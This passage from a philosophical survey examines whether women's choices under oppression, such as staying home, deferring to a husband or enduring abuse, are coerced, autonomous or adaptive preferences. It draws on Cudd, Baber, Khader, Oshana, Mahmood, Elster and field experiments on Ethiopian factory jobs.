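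Their decision also helps keep wages unequal. Suppose an employer can spend $20,000 on training a recruit and gets back $30,000 if the recruit stays. If nine men in ten stay, training a man brings in $27,000 on average. If only six women in ten stay, because the rest have made Lisa's choice, training a woman brings in $18,000, which is less than the training costs. So the employer trains the men, and even women who would have stayed end up in worse jobs. The next couple then face the same wage gap and have the same reason to keep the woman at home. Cudd calls this an "invisible foot". No single couple can stop it by choosing differently, so it is one of the many-person traps discussed later.

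### Coercion without a robber

Cudd is replying to the philosopher Michael Levin, who argued that sex roles are not oppressive if they result from what men and women prefer. She answers that a choice can be both rational and coerced, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint. Nobody threatens Lisa, though, so Cudd needs a broader definition of coercion, under which an institution coerces the members of a group if it unfairly limits their choices relative to those of other groups.

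The word "unfairly" is there because of an example from Robert Nozick. Twenty-six men and twenty-six women all want to marry, and everyone ranks the members of the other sex in the same order. The top-ranked pair marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman have only each other. Their options are poor, but Nozick says nobody has forced their choice, because everyone else acted within their rights. Cudd agrees that bad options alone do not amount to coercion, but she objects that Nozick considers only whether anyone's rights were violated, when the rules themselves may be unfair.

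Her own example is a marriage market in which only men may propose. In a version with four people, Ali likes Cleo best and Ben likes Dora best, while Cleo prefers Ben and Dora prefers Ali. All four would rather marry their second choice than stay single. Ali proposes to Cleo and Ben to Dora. Each woman has one offer and sensibly accepts it, so both men get their first choice and both women their second. If only the women proposed, they would get their first choice and the men their second. Everyone in this example is free to refuse under either rule, but the side that proposes does better.

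How far this applies to Lisa depends on whether the wage gap is unfair. Cudd defines fairness only briefly, as roughly what people would agree to without knowing their own place in society. Someone who thinks the gap is fair will not accept that Lisa was coerced. That disagreement is about whether she has a complaint against society, not whether she acted against her own interests, which depends on what else she could have done.

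### From "her best option" to "no mistake"

The argument that a woman like Lisa has not acted against her interests goes like this, with S for the person:

1. S chose the best of the options open to her.
2. If she did, nothing else she could have done would have been better for her.
3. A person acts against her interests only if she could have done something else that would have been better for her.
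4. So S did not act against her interests.

The third premise restates what the charge means. Choices like Lisa's do hurt women in general, and so hurt Lisa, but her own contribution to the wage gap is tiny, and everyone else's choices would hurt her whatever she did.

The second premise is true only if "best" means best for S. People also call an option best when they rank it highest all things considered, as the father with the insurance policy ranked his own death. Larry and Lisa chose what was best for the family. To see whether staying at home is also best for Lisa, suppose that they share their income equally while they are married. After ten years both of them work, whether they separate or stay together for another twenty.

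For the first ten years Lisa gets half of $50,000 rather than half of $40,000, which makes her $50,000 better off in total. If the marriage lasts, the couple then earn $97,000 a year between them instead of $92,000, and over twenty years her half of the difference comes to another $50,000. If it ends, she lives on $32,000 a year instead of $52,000 and loses $400,000 over the same period. Writing *p* for the chance that they separate, her expected gain from being the one who stays at home is:

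50,000 + (1 − *p*) × 50,000 − *p* × 400,000 = 100,000 − 450,000*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below two in nine, or about 22 per cent. If she thinks separation is more likely than that, the arrangement that is best for the family is worse for her, at least financially. The calculation leaves out pay rises within each period and any divorce settlement. It also assumes that Larry keeps sharing equally, but Cudd thinks he may stop once he has more power than she does.

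Even then, the charge against Lisa may fail, because she cannot make Larry stay at home. He would have less money under that arrangement whether or not the marriage lasted, so he has good reason to refuse, and he is in a better position to walk away. Without his agreement, she can keep her job and accept childcare that she thinks is worse, or she can give up on marriage or children. Cudd points out that each of these options thwarts something Lisa wants. If they are all worse for her than staying at home, she has not acted against her interests, even though a better arrangement is easy to describe.

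Most real disputes are about the first premise, because a person can choose carefully and still be wrong about her options. Baber discusses Vasanti, an Indian woman whose life Nussbaum recounts, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She believed that if she left, she would have to beg and sleep in the street. When she did leave, her family took her back, contrary to custom. If they would have done so all along, she had been passing up a better life for years. But staying was sensible given what she had reason to believe. She needed only accurate information, as Marta did when she mistook a permanent post for a temporary one.

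### Choosing an option and endorsing the menu

Even if the first premise holds for someone, it does not follow that she is doing well or that she approves of the options she was given. Baber argues that someone who prefers one thing to another may still rank both near the bottom of everything she can imagine. Vasanti's order of preference was probably a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home. By staying, she showed that she preferred the second to the third, not that she wanted to be beaten. Baber compares this to her own refusal to teach summer school. She would like more money, but not if she has to teach more to get it.

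The same reasoning applies to people who do not seem to mind. Jayamma, another of the women in Nussbaum's account, hauls bricks at a kiln, where women do heavier work than men for less pay and have no chance of promotion. She does not protest, and Nussbaum suggests that she lacks any sense of being wronged. Baber thinks that Jayamma has looked at how things go for women like her, concluded that she will not get a better job, and decided not to be miserable about it as well. She would rather do the job calmly than angrily, and she can still want a better one very much.

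The only way to find out how someone ranks an option she does not have is to offer it to her. Baber points out that the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options when they appeared, unlike the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who sided with their captors and defended them even after their release. This is true of Vasanti, who left and did not go back, but Jayamma had no such offer. Baber complains that Nussbaum is speculating about Jayamma's idea of her rights, but Baber is also speculating when she says that Jayamma would jump at a better job, though her guess seems safer.

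Even women who say they accept bad treatment may not be endorsing it. In a survey that Baber quotes, 96 per cent of Rwandan women said that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many were reporting the local rules, especially if they had never heard of any others. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, which she credits to education and wider knowledge of how other people live. She may be right, but the share would also have fallen if the women had sincerely held the old view and then changed their minds.

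Banning the veil takes away the option a woman has chosen without giving her the one she would have preferred. Narayan opposes such bans, partly because they expose women to the police, and asks readers to imagine officers chasing women who wear makeup and making them scrub their faces. She favours policies that give women more options, such as better access to education and jobs.

Ordinary people seem fairly willing to accept that someone in a bad situation can choose sensibly. Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, asked people about a story of a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to regard her attitude as rational, free and an expression of who she was. Some philosophers hold instead that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational, lack autonomy or be untrue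 to her identity. Respondents' answers varied with their gender and politics. Changing the cultural setting of the story made no difference, which is mildly encouraging given Narayan's concern about stereotypes.

Popular opinion cannot settle whether a real woman in that position has chosen well. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found some tendency to blame the victim. People who think someone chose freely can easily conclude that she has herself to blame, which is why Cudd insists that choices like Lisa's are coerced.

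### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

People often defend low-paid factory work by arguing that it must be the best job workers can get, since they queue up for it. Blattman and Dercon (2016), in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, tested this with five Ethiopian firms, which bottled water, grew vegetables, grew flowers, and made shoes and clothing. Between 2010 and 2013 the firms screened 947 suitable applicants for entry-level jobs. The applicants' average age was 22, and about four in five were women. The researchers randomly assigned 304 to receive a job offer, 285 to receive five days of business training and about $300 in cash, and 358 to a control group that received neither.

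Nearly a third of the people offered a job had left the firm within a month, and 77 per cent had left within a year. After a year, those offered a job were earning no more on average than the control group. They also reported worse health, with 7.3 per cent having great difficulty with everyday tasks such as carrying water or standing all day, compared with 4 per cent of the control group. These health figures are based on small numbers, 15 people in one group and 10 in the other. The people who received cash and training were earning a third more than the control group, but this was only about a dollar a week.

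The factory may have been the applicants' best option on the day they applied, but on these figures an observer could not infer from the queue at the gate that it was their best option over the year. About two-thirds of them had not worked in the previous four weeks. Blattman and Dercon conclude that most took the job as a stopgap while they looked for something better, and that they understood the health risks at least in part. Informal work, such as casual labour or petty trading, paid more per hour but was not always available. The surveys took place 11 and 13 months after the job offers, so they did not measure the job's value in the first few weeks. It is sensible for someone without work to take a poor job and leave when a better one turns up.

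Not everyone fits that description. Most applicants knew little about the work beforehand, and many learned what it paid only when the firm hired them. Workers often quit before finding anything else, which suggests that some discovered the job was worse than having none. The averages also hide differences between people. There is weak evidence that the offer nearly doubled income among applicants whose background predicted low earnings, mostly by giving them more hours. An outsider who knew only the overall result could not have told a particular applicant whether to accept.

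The effect of the cash grant is relevant to Baber's distinction. The recipients had all applied for a factory job, but a year after getting money to start a business instead, only 9 per cent were doing industrial work, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. Their applications showed that they preferred the factory to what they had at the time, but not whether they preferred it to a small business they could not yet afford to start.

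Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, followed up after five years and found that both the extra earnings and the health problems had disappeared. Many grant recipients had closed their businesses, and only one person in six was still in factory work. Early results were better in another Ethiopian trial. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), in *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?*, followed 687 young women who were looking for work at a new industrial park, and helped a randomly chosen group of them apply. Eight months later, the women who got help were more likely to have a job and were earning more, but after four years these advantages had largely gone. An adviser who knew only the first trial might have told these women not to apply, and they would have missed months of better pay.

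## Whether oppression impairs autonomy

If men and women earned the same, Lisa would have no financial reason to be the one who stays at home. But equal pay might change nothing for Hill's Deferential Wife, who has few interests of her own and puts her husband's first. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. When he finds a better job in another city, she moves willingly and gives almost no weight to the friends she leaves behind. She is not bargaining in Kandiyoti's sense, because she does not give way to get concessions in return.

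In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (2012) asks whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. His example of a wife who defers to her husband puzzled him because, if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody seems to have a right to complain. Feminist philosophers have since used her mainly to test theories of autonomy. She clearly has agency, since she acts for a reason, her husband's wishes, but the philosophers disagree about whether she governs herself. If she does, her choices are evidence about what is good for her, though not proof, because people can freely sacrifice their own interests. If she does not, an observer has some excuse for discounting her choices.

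### Wholeheartedness and reflection

In *procedural* theories of autonomy, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how the person relates to it, not on what she wants. In Harry Frankfurt's version, a desire is autonomous if she wholeheartedly identifies with it. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes fails this test when he lights one. The Deferential Wife passes because she feels no ambivalence about her role. Webster, in *Socially Embedded Agency*, thinks the wife is a model case of someone who lacks autonomy because she is so wholeheartedly committed to deferring.

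Manipulation is also a problem for Frankfurt's theory. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and a wholehearted identification with it, and the desire would still count as autonomous, because autonomy on this theory depends only on the person's present state of mind. John Christman therefore asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she thought about how she came to have it. Marilyn Friedman requires the person to have reflected on what she wants and endorsed it, but this reflection can consist partly of feeling and imagining.

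Friedman holds that the wife is not autonomous unless she has thought about her life, a condition Hill leaves out. If she has, and deferring expresses what she cares about most deeply, she is autonomous, though less so than a woman who rejects such norms altogether. Friedman takes the same view of a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. That woman may realise that staying will leave her less able to run her own life later, and still rank other things higher. Friedman concedes that people who reflect under such pressure are less likely to discover what they really care about.

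Paul Benson objects that people can absorb some norms so deeply that they would not reject them on reflection. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who excels at her work and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. If she thought about where this concern came from, she would probably not object to it, because she sincerely believes that a woman's worth depends partly on her looks. She therefore passes Christman's test. A student whose parents taught her that looks are unimportant would pass in the same way. A proceduralist can reply that both students got their values from other people, and that preferring the second upbringing is a judgement about which values are better.

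Procedural theories can still recognise some of the damage that an upbringing does. Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, and thinks people can have these skills in one part of life and lack them in another. A girl whose family assumes she will marry may become very good at deciding particular matters without ever considering whether to marry. The Deferential Wife might likewise make excellent judgements about dinner parties without questioning her deference to her husband.

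### Self-worth and answering for oneself

Benson came to think that autonomy also requires a sense of one's own worth. His example is an excitable, passionate woman whose physician husband treats her temperament as an illness. Because she trusts both him and medicine, she concludes, on what look like good grounds, that she is unstable. She can still reason well, but she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. On this view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy if years of deferring to her husband have had a similar effect on her. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, gives a related diagnosis of servility, in which the servile person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, either because she is unaware of them or because she values them too little.

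The wife may not think badly of herself. She may be proud of how well she looks after her husband, and regard women who argue with theirs as failures. On Westlund's theory, her autonomy depends on whether she holds herself answerable for her commitments when someone challenges them, not on how highly she rates herself. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund explains that she has never been tempted by the idea of a "true" self behind a person's actions. In her view, a motive is a person's own because the person is answerable for it.

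On Westlund's theory, the Deferential Wife is not autonomous because, when asked why she always defers, she can only refer the questioner to what her husband thinks. The Anti-Feminist defers just as much, but she is autonomous because she has a creed that explains why and is willing to discuss it, even if no argument ever changes her mind. If she merely repeats that the Bible tells her to obey her husband, however, and refuses to discuss it further, Westlund thinks she hardly differs from the Deferential Wife.

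An observer can therefore try to judge her autonomy by talking to her. J. Y. Lee recommends Westlund's theory partly for this reason, since a person's own sense of whether she is autonomous can conflict with what outsiders conclude. But a conversation can mislead. Westlund does not require anyone to give reasons on demand, and she thinks a challenge is legitimate only if it makes sense given the relationship between the two people. Marta's brother can fairly ask why she turned down the job, but if a stranger asks and she snubs him, the stranger learns nothing about her autonomy.

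Some people can also defend oppressive norms fluently, as Benson's student could. Natalie Stoljar concludes in *Answerability* (2018) that answerability may be enough to make someone morally responsible for what she does but is not enough to make her autonomous.

### What she wants and how she lives

Stoljar had earlier proposed a more direct way of ruling such cases out. In a 2000 paper, she named "the feminist intuition", the idea that a preference shaped by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. *Strongly substantive* theories incorporate this intuition by limiting what a person can autonomously want. On these theories, the Deferential Wife's desire to be subservient is not autonomous, however carefully she has considered it or however well she defends it. Susan Babbitt similarly argues that full information would not change the wife's mind, because servility is part of her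 sense of who she is, and that sense would have to change first.

The standard objection to these theories is that a person can govern herself without governing herself well. We ordinarily think that people can make terrible choices that are entirely their own. A second objection is that if a choice is autonomous only when it serves the wife's objective interests, as Babbitt's approach suggests, an observer must know that deferring is bad for her before he can say that she lacks autonomy. He therefore cannot cite her lack of autonomy as a reason to think that deferring is bad for her.

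Marina Oshana reaches the same verdict on different grounds. For her, autonomy is having actual power over the important matters in one's life, and the wife lacks it "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". A contented medieval serf is not autonomous either, because his lord controls the routine business of his life. A newly released prisoner who longs to go back is autonomous, provided he can reason competently, because he now controls his own affairs. Theories like this are *socially constitutive*, meaning that being autonomous consists partly in having certain social conditions. Other theorists say only that good conditions help people develop autonomy.

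Oshana's best-known example is an imaginary woman in Afghanistan under the Taliban who sincerely embraces her position. She cannot support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and needs a male relative's company and permission to travel. Oshana allows that the woman may be psychologically healthy and that her original decision to accept this life may have been autonomous, but holds that her life is not autonomous because other people now run it. Herr, in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, doubts that many such women existed. She cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's account that the overwhelming majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or quietly, and that the few who believed in them enjoyed high status as enforcers. The example can still illustrate what Oshana's theory implies, but it is weak evidence of how people living under the Taliban thought.

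Oshana's verdict on the Deferential Wife raises the question of whether the wife lacks power, which Hill's description leaves open. If her husband controls the money and can throw her out, she plainly does. But if the house is in her name and he would give way at once when she objected, it is less clear whether she lacks power or merely never uses it.

### The lowest bar

The wife passes Narayan's minimal test, which people fail only if they are coerced or seriously impaired. Sarah Buss similarly thinks that people govern themselves unless an affliction such as intense fear, pain or depression distorts their reasoning. Nothing in Hill's description suggests that the wife is ill or frightened.

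Narayan mainly wants to limit when the state may interfere with people's choices, and a low threshold for autonomy suits that purpose. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, oppression does not usually make people ill or involve threats at gunpoint, so minimal tests of autonomy miss most of what it might do to them.

The theories also differ in what would change their verdict.

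| Theory | Is the Deferential Wife autonomous? | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholeheartedness | Yes | She is torn about deferring |
| Friedman: reflection | Only if she has reflected and endorses deferring | Learning whether she has |
| Benson: self-worth | No, if she thinks herself unfit to answer for her conduct | She regards herself as competent |
| Westlund: answerability | No | She will defend deferring for reasons other than her husband's say-so |
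| Stoljar in 2000: limits on content | No | She stops wanting to be subservient |
| Oshana: actual power | No | She gains control of her life, even if she still wants to defer |
| Narayan and Buss: minimal tests | Yes | Someone coerces her, or she is seriously impaired |

### The agency dilemma

Serene Khader uses the term *agency dilemma* for the difficulty writers on oppression face in representing deprived people as agents "without thereby obscuring the reality of their victimization". If they stress what oppression does to a woman's mind, they make her sound as if she needs others to decide for her, but if they stress how shrewdly she copes, oppression can look fairly harmless.

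Ward (2024), in *Theorizing Non-Ideal Agency*, traces the dilemma to a long dispute among feminists. Writers of the 1980s and 1990s such as Catharine MacKinnon and Sandra Bartky looked for coercion and internalised oppression behind women's apparent consent. Narayan and others replied that these writers knew too little about the women they described, many of whom were acting sensibly on values that outsiders did not share. Ward thinks both sides spent too much effort deciding who has agency. The people who decide this usually have more power than the people they assess, and a mistake in either direction can do harm. Officials who deny someone's agency may make her decisions for her. Governments also exaggerate the agency of refugees, treating flight as a free choice, to justify keeping them out.

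Webster responds to the dilemma by looking for something between full autonomy and the mere ability to form intentions and find means to one's ends, which almost everyone has. Webster finds it in the way people from marginalised groups negotiate conflicting social expectations. Pointing to minor choices is not enough for Webster either, because a woman whose choice of career was shaped by oppression will find little comfort in hearing that she decides autonomously whether to walk or cycle to work. Ward suggests specifying what a person lacks. A woman may have little *political* agency, meaning little capacity to shape the institutions that govern her life, and still have plenty of *epistemic* agency, in that she understands her situation and shares what she knows with others. Ward's approach seems better, because an observer can describe what a woman has lost through oppression without implying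 that she cannot think.

### Khader's case against socially constitutive autonomy

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that theories like Oshana's make things worse for the people they are meant to help. Philosophers' intuitions about oppressed people's autonomy conflict, so she proposes to judge a theory by what follows from using it. One thing feminists use the idea of autonomy for is to limit paternalism. Her argument about this use runs as follows:

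1. Suppose that autonomy consists partly in living under good social conditions.
2. Oppressed people, by definition, do not live under those conditions.
3. So they are less autonomous than the people who dominate them, however well they think.
4. The usual reason for not overriding a competent adult for her own good is that doing so violates her autonomy.
5. So this reason protects oppressed people less than it protects everyone else.
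6. And if better opportunities are part of autonomy, forcing them on someone may even count as making her more autonomous.

Khader worries that outsiders often misjudge what people will lose from a change, though she does not think interference is always wrong. Narayan's veiled Pirzada women, for example, depend partly on income from a shrine that profits from their reputation for purity, so a reform that closed the shrine would hurt them. A theory that counts opportunities and self-government as parts of one good can hide such losses, because it implies that more opportunities make up for less self-government.

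Feminists also use autonomy as an ideal of character, which Khader illustrates with Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Her firm expects her to straighten her hair, keep a certain figure, dress expensively and always be agreeable. Complying brings her better cases and promotions, but it also helps sustain the expectation for other women. If autonomy means using the opportunities her society actually offers, Lydia should comply, which reinforces her own subordination. If it means living as an equal, she should act as though the penalties did not exist, and she will suffer them. Khader points out that one woman who ignores a norm rarely changes it. A theory that lists only the conditions Lydia ought to have does not help her decide what to do.

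Oshana, one of the defenders of relational theories, replies that social conditions diminish people's autonomy, and that a concept describing this does nothing to them. Khader answers that we have some choice about which concepts to use and should consider how people will use them. She quotes the editors of a collection on autonomy and law, who report that some people infer from relational theories that women's "illiberal" choices deserve no respect. This is fairly weak evidence of harm, but Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve a person's autonomy.

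Another reply is that something other than autonomy can protect people from interference. Catriona Mackenzie suggests rationality, Stoljar appeals to harm, and Oshana sometimes appeals to freedom from interference itself. Khader objects that liberals such as Mill valued non-interference largely because it lets people live autonomous lives, so these substitutes still rely on autonomy. Stoljar also argues that women need only the opportunity to defy oppressive norms, and that nobody has to force them to take it. Khader responds that some opportunities depend on coercion. Compulsory vaccination best secures the opportunity to avoid rubella, and Clare Chambers has defended a ban on breast implants on similar grounds.

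Mackenzie's fuller answer divides autonomy into three dimensions. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to shape one's life, *self-governance* is having the skills to do so, and *self-authorisation* is regarding oneself as entitled to do so. A reformer can then identify which of these someone lacks, and need not conclude that a woman with few opportunities cannot decide for herself. Khader accepts that this separates opportunities from skills, but says it does not explain why respecting a woman's decisions should take priority over improving her opportunities. She also thinks it odd to call opportunities part of autonomy. A girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class might end up taking it because she mistook the room number. She would have gained an opportunity, but would hardly have exercised self-government.

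The fourth step seems to me the weakest. Khader's own remarks about the shrine suggest that outsiders tend to get things wrong, which is a reason against paternalism regardless of how autonomous anyone is. A defender of Oshana could rely on that reason and still say, correctly, that a serf does not control his life. Khader makes a strong case that people's protection from interference should not depend on their social conditions, but she does not show that the word "autonomy" can never describe those conditions.

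In earlier work, Khader implied that a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering her husband acts autonomously. Mackenzie objects, and Webster agrees, that this confuses deliberating autonomously with choosing effective means to an end. The woman may well have found the safest course open to her, but finding it is a low standard for autonomy.

### The mosque movement in Cairo

Most of these theories treat a woman's submission as something that needs explaining. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood questioned this in *Politics of Piety* (2005), a study of the women's mosque movement in Egypt. Women from many social backgrounds met each week to study the Quran and other religious writings, first in their homes and then in mosques, where Egyptian women had never before held public meetings. They tried to cultivate modesty, fear of God, and *sabr*, which means persevering through hardship without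 complaint, by practising until these responses came without thought.

The movement gave women a new public role, but they did not use it to challenge men's authority. A woman could teach other women but not men, and she could not preach the sermon or lead the prayers. Mahmood argued that an observer who recognises agency only in resistance will misunderstand these women. She described their agency as the capacities and skills they needed for particular kinds of moral action. She argued that submission can be a way to acquire such abilities, as when a pianist submits to years of painful practice and a teacher's authority in order to play well.

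Herr applies Oshana's and Westlund's theories to the movement and concludes that the women would not count as autonomous under either. Under Oshana's, this is because the women impose conformist expectations on themselves. Westlund's is harder to apply because the women argued a good deal. In one mosque, students aged fifteen to twenty-two vigorously disputed their teachers' rules about mixing with unrelated men. But everyone involved agreed that God required women to be chaste and modest. Herr thinks that if a critic asked why they obeyed God, they would refer the critic back to God, much as the Deferential Wife refers people to her husband. Herr concludes that autonomy is an ideal of modern liberal societies and a poor measure of agency elsewhere.

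This may be hasty. Everyone eventually reaches a commitment they cannot justify further, and a liberal asked why people matter equally may also end up repeating herself. If stopping at a basic commitment ruled out autonomy, few people would be autonomous. Unlike the Deferential Wife, the women could give detailed reasons for nearly everything they did.

Critics have accused Mahmood of cultural relativism. If agency is just skill in the virtues that a tradition teaches, it is hard to see how anyone could criticise the tradition for what it does to women. Herr tries to avoid this problem by basing agency on the capacity to tell right from wrong, which people in all cultures share. Mahmood told Herr, however, that she had not meant to offer an alternative to the liberal conception. The comparison with the pianist is also incomplete, because a pianist's training does not normally teach her that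 her sex disqualifies her from conducting. Khader, in later work that Ward discusses, adds that showing women have agency is not enough for feminist politics, and that feminists also have to ask "what agency brings about in the world".

Mahmood's evidence comes from women who chose to attend lessons. It shows that some women actively pursue a life that an outsider might have attributed to pressure, but it shows much less about women who live under the same norms and never sought them out.

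### Complicity

Knowles, in *Beyond adaptive preferences*, considers women who help to maintain their own subordination although little seems to force them to. She thinks most explanations assume that people naturally move towards flourishing unless something gets in the way, so theorists always look for an obstacle, such as deprivation, interference or a forced trade-off. Her main counterexample is the "female chauvinist pig", a figure from a 2005 book by the journalist Ariel Levy. This woman is well educated and well off, has other careers open to her, and enthusiastically joins in a culture that treats women as sexual objects. She does not seem to lack self-respect, and she often describes her choices as feminist.

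Knowles draws her explanation from Heidegger and other philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who start from everyday experience. They hold that people find it unnerving that nothing settles how they should live, and escape the anxiety by treating a social role as if it were binding. Knowles calls this *global self-subordination*. Men do it too, as when an office worker never asks whether he has to live as he does. *Local self-subordination* results from particular oppressive conditions, as when a woman eats less than she needs because keeping her male relatives happy is the best way to stay safe. Knowles thinks women who uphold sexist norms are usually doing both.

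This would explain why some people do not take better options when they get them. It also avoids portraying complicit women as unusually defective, since everyone has the tendency. But it is difficult to test, because it would also fit a woman who stubbornly clung to the role of rebel. Knowles says we should take women seriously when they report enjoying this culture, yet an observer who attributes their enjoyment to a hidden fear of freedom goes well beyond what they said.

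Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, describes women who reinforce their own subordination by trying to govern themselves. One, an American student, appeared in violent and degrading pornography and told interviewers that it had given her back her agency and made her feel strong and independent. A proceduralist will struggle to say what went wrong, because nobody coerced her and she could explain her reasons. A theorist who looks for a desire to be subservient will not find one in what she said. Martin argues that people learn what they value partly by acting on it, and have to do so in ways their society recognises. If a culture equates a woman's power with her sexual availability, a woman who wants power may pursue it in that form.

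On Martin's account, an observer can agree with such a woman about what matters and disagree only about whether she is getting it. That disagreement is easier to discuss than whether she is running away from her freedom. She may reply that she is getting what matters, and she knows more about that than the observer does.

### Disagreements about her and about the word

Some of the dispute over the Deferential Wife would disappear if Hill had told us more about her. We do not know whether she has ever imagined another life, whether she thinks herself incompetent, what she would say to a friend who challenged her, or what her husband would do if she refused him. These are factual questions, so two observers who disagree about them could in principle find out who is right.

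Suppose they do, and learn that she has thought hard about her life, defends it cheerfully and thinks well of herself, but has no money of her own and could not leave. Friedman would call her autonomous and Oshana would not, even though they would agree on the facts about her, because they use the word for different purposes. Someone who uses it to identify people whose decisions others must respect will set a low bar, as Narayan does, while someone who uses it to describe what oppression takes away will include power and opportunities. The two could agree that she thinks for herself and has little control over her life, and stop arguing about which of these is autonomy. They might still disagree about the moral question of whether anyone should interfere, which defining autonomy would not settle.

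To judge whether she acts against her interests, an observer needs to know both how much power she has and whether she thinks for herself. He needs the first to work out what else she could have done, and the second to decide how far to treat her choices as evidence of what she values. If she has never asked herself what she would like, her choices are much better evidence of her husband's tastes than of her own.

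## Preferences that adapt to limited options

The Deferential Wife takes her wants from her husband. People also fit their wants to their circumstances by losing interest in things they cannot have. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) used this example to raise a problem for utilitarians, who think that society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. If the fox does not want the grapes, keeping him away from them frustrates none of his wants. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not get them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping him away.

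### How sour grapes works

Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with. Elster thinks people often relieve this strain unintentionally, through something like a drive that lowers the value they place on what they cannot get. He compares this with the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes does not notice this happening, and if asked why he gave up, he would say that the grapes were sour rather than that he could not jump high enough.

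A person can also change her wants on purpose after recognising that she is frustrated and why. Elster calls this *character planning* and associates it with the Stoics and Buddhists. The person may end up with the same wants as someone who adapted without noticing, but Elster expects two differences. In sour grapes, people usually disparage what they cannot have, while in character planning they learn to appreciate what they can have. A man in a less than perfect marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he might learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Sour grapes also tends to make people want even less than they could get.

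Wishful thinking also relieves frustration, but it changes what people believe about their situation rather than what they want. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that their superiors fear their ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is sour grapes. Elster also denies that the powerful usually cause adaptation. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks the subjects adapt because they would find constant frustration unbearable.

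### Whether the preference would survive

Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to the city and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may simply have got used to it. Elster's test is to send him back to the farm. He will still prefer the city if he learned something, but will come to prefer the farm again if he had only got used to the city. By the same reasoning, the fox's dislike of the grapes was adaptive if he starts eating them as soon as someone lowers the branch. Elster does not treat the test as conclusive, because addictions are also hard to reverse but are not a form of learning.

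Observers can seldom run this experiment, so he suggests some indirect signs. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. If she wants many things that she cannot have, she evidently does not habitually adjust her wants to her options, which is some reason to trust her other wants.

Elster tentatively offers a third, more formal sign. If a person's preferences are autonomous, there should be no x and y such that she prefers x to y when her options are S₁ (x P₁ y) but y to x when they are S₂ (y P₂ x). When her options change, she may start or stop caring about the difference between two things, but she should not reverse her ranking of them. A fox who gives up on grapes, for example, has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Elster's example of a reversal is a man who,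 while free, would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to want most to be a guard, with freedom second and life as a prisoner last.

These signs work less well for Marta. In the version where her husband is willing to move, she wants to stay, is free to stay, and knows that she could go, so by Elster's first sign her preference is not adaptive. Yet moving for a job never appealed to her because wives did not do it where she grew up. Elster could reply that a preference is no longer adaptive in his sense if it persists once the option is available again, but people who write about oppression still worry about preferences that outlast the limits that produced them.

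### More options and less satisfaction

Elster's larger example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose it gave people more but increased their wants even further. Invented satisfaction scores for a typical villager illustrate the difficulty.

| | Life in the village | Life in the factory town | Life in a richer town |
|---|---|---|---|
| With village tastes | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| With town tastes | 4 | 8 | 12 |

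Villagers think they have the best life available. After they move to a town and their tastes change, they prefer the town to the village and would like a richer town even more, but their satisfaction score falls from 10 to 8. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that they should have stayed in the village. One who looks only at how people rank the alternatives gets no answer, because they ranked the village above the town before the move and below it afterwards.

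Elster thinks the loss of satisfaction was sometimes worth it, because people who had stopped adapting to their lot were more autonomous. "We do not want to solve social problems by issuing vast doses of tranquillisers", he writes, and he thinks we should not want people to tranquillise themselves either. He therefore objects that the contented villagers' wants are not fully their own, not that the villagers are less happy than they feel. He concedes that he cannot define an autonomous want and can only list some ways wants fail to be autonomous.

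### Beggars, housewives and Vasanti

Amartya Sen had a more practical worry, that an economist who measures welfare by how satisfied people are will find little wrong with the lives of those who have given up hoping for anything better. His examples include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who take pleasure in "small mercies" and suppress their suffering to survive. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, points out that these people do not seem to be fooling themselves as the fox does. Many of them know that they are suffering and work hard not to dwell on it, which looks more like what Elster calls character planning. Sen's point holds in both cases, because a satisfaction survey would still mislead the economist.

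Nussbaum's main case is Vasanti, whose husband beat her. Nussbaum says Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad but regarded it as part of a woman's lot, and did not think it violated her rights. Baber thinks Vasanti had always wanted a home without beatings. Both readings can be true, because a person can badly want something without believing that anyone owes it to her. Vasanti may have adapted only her beliefs about what she could claim.

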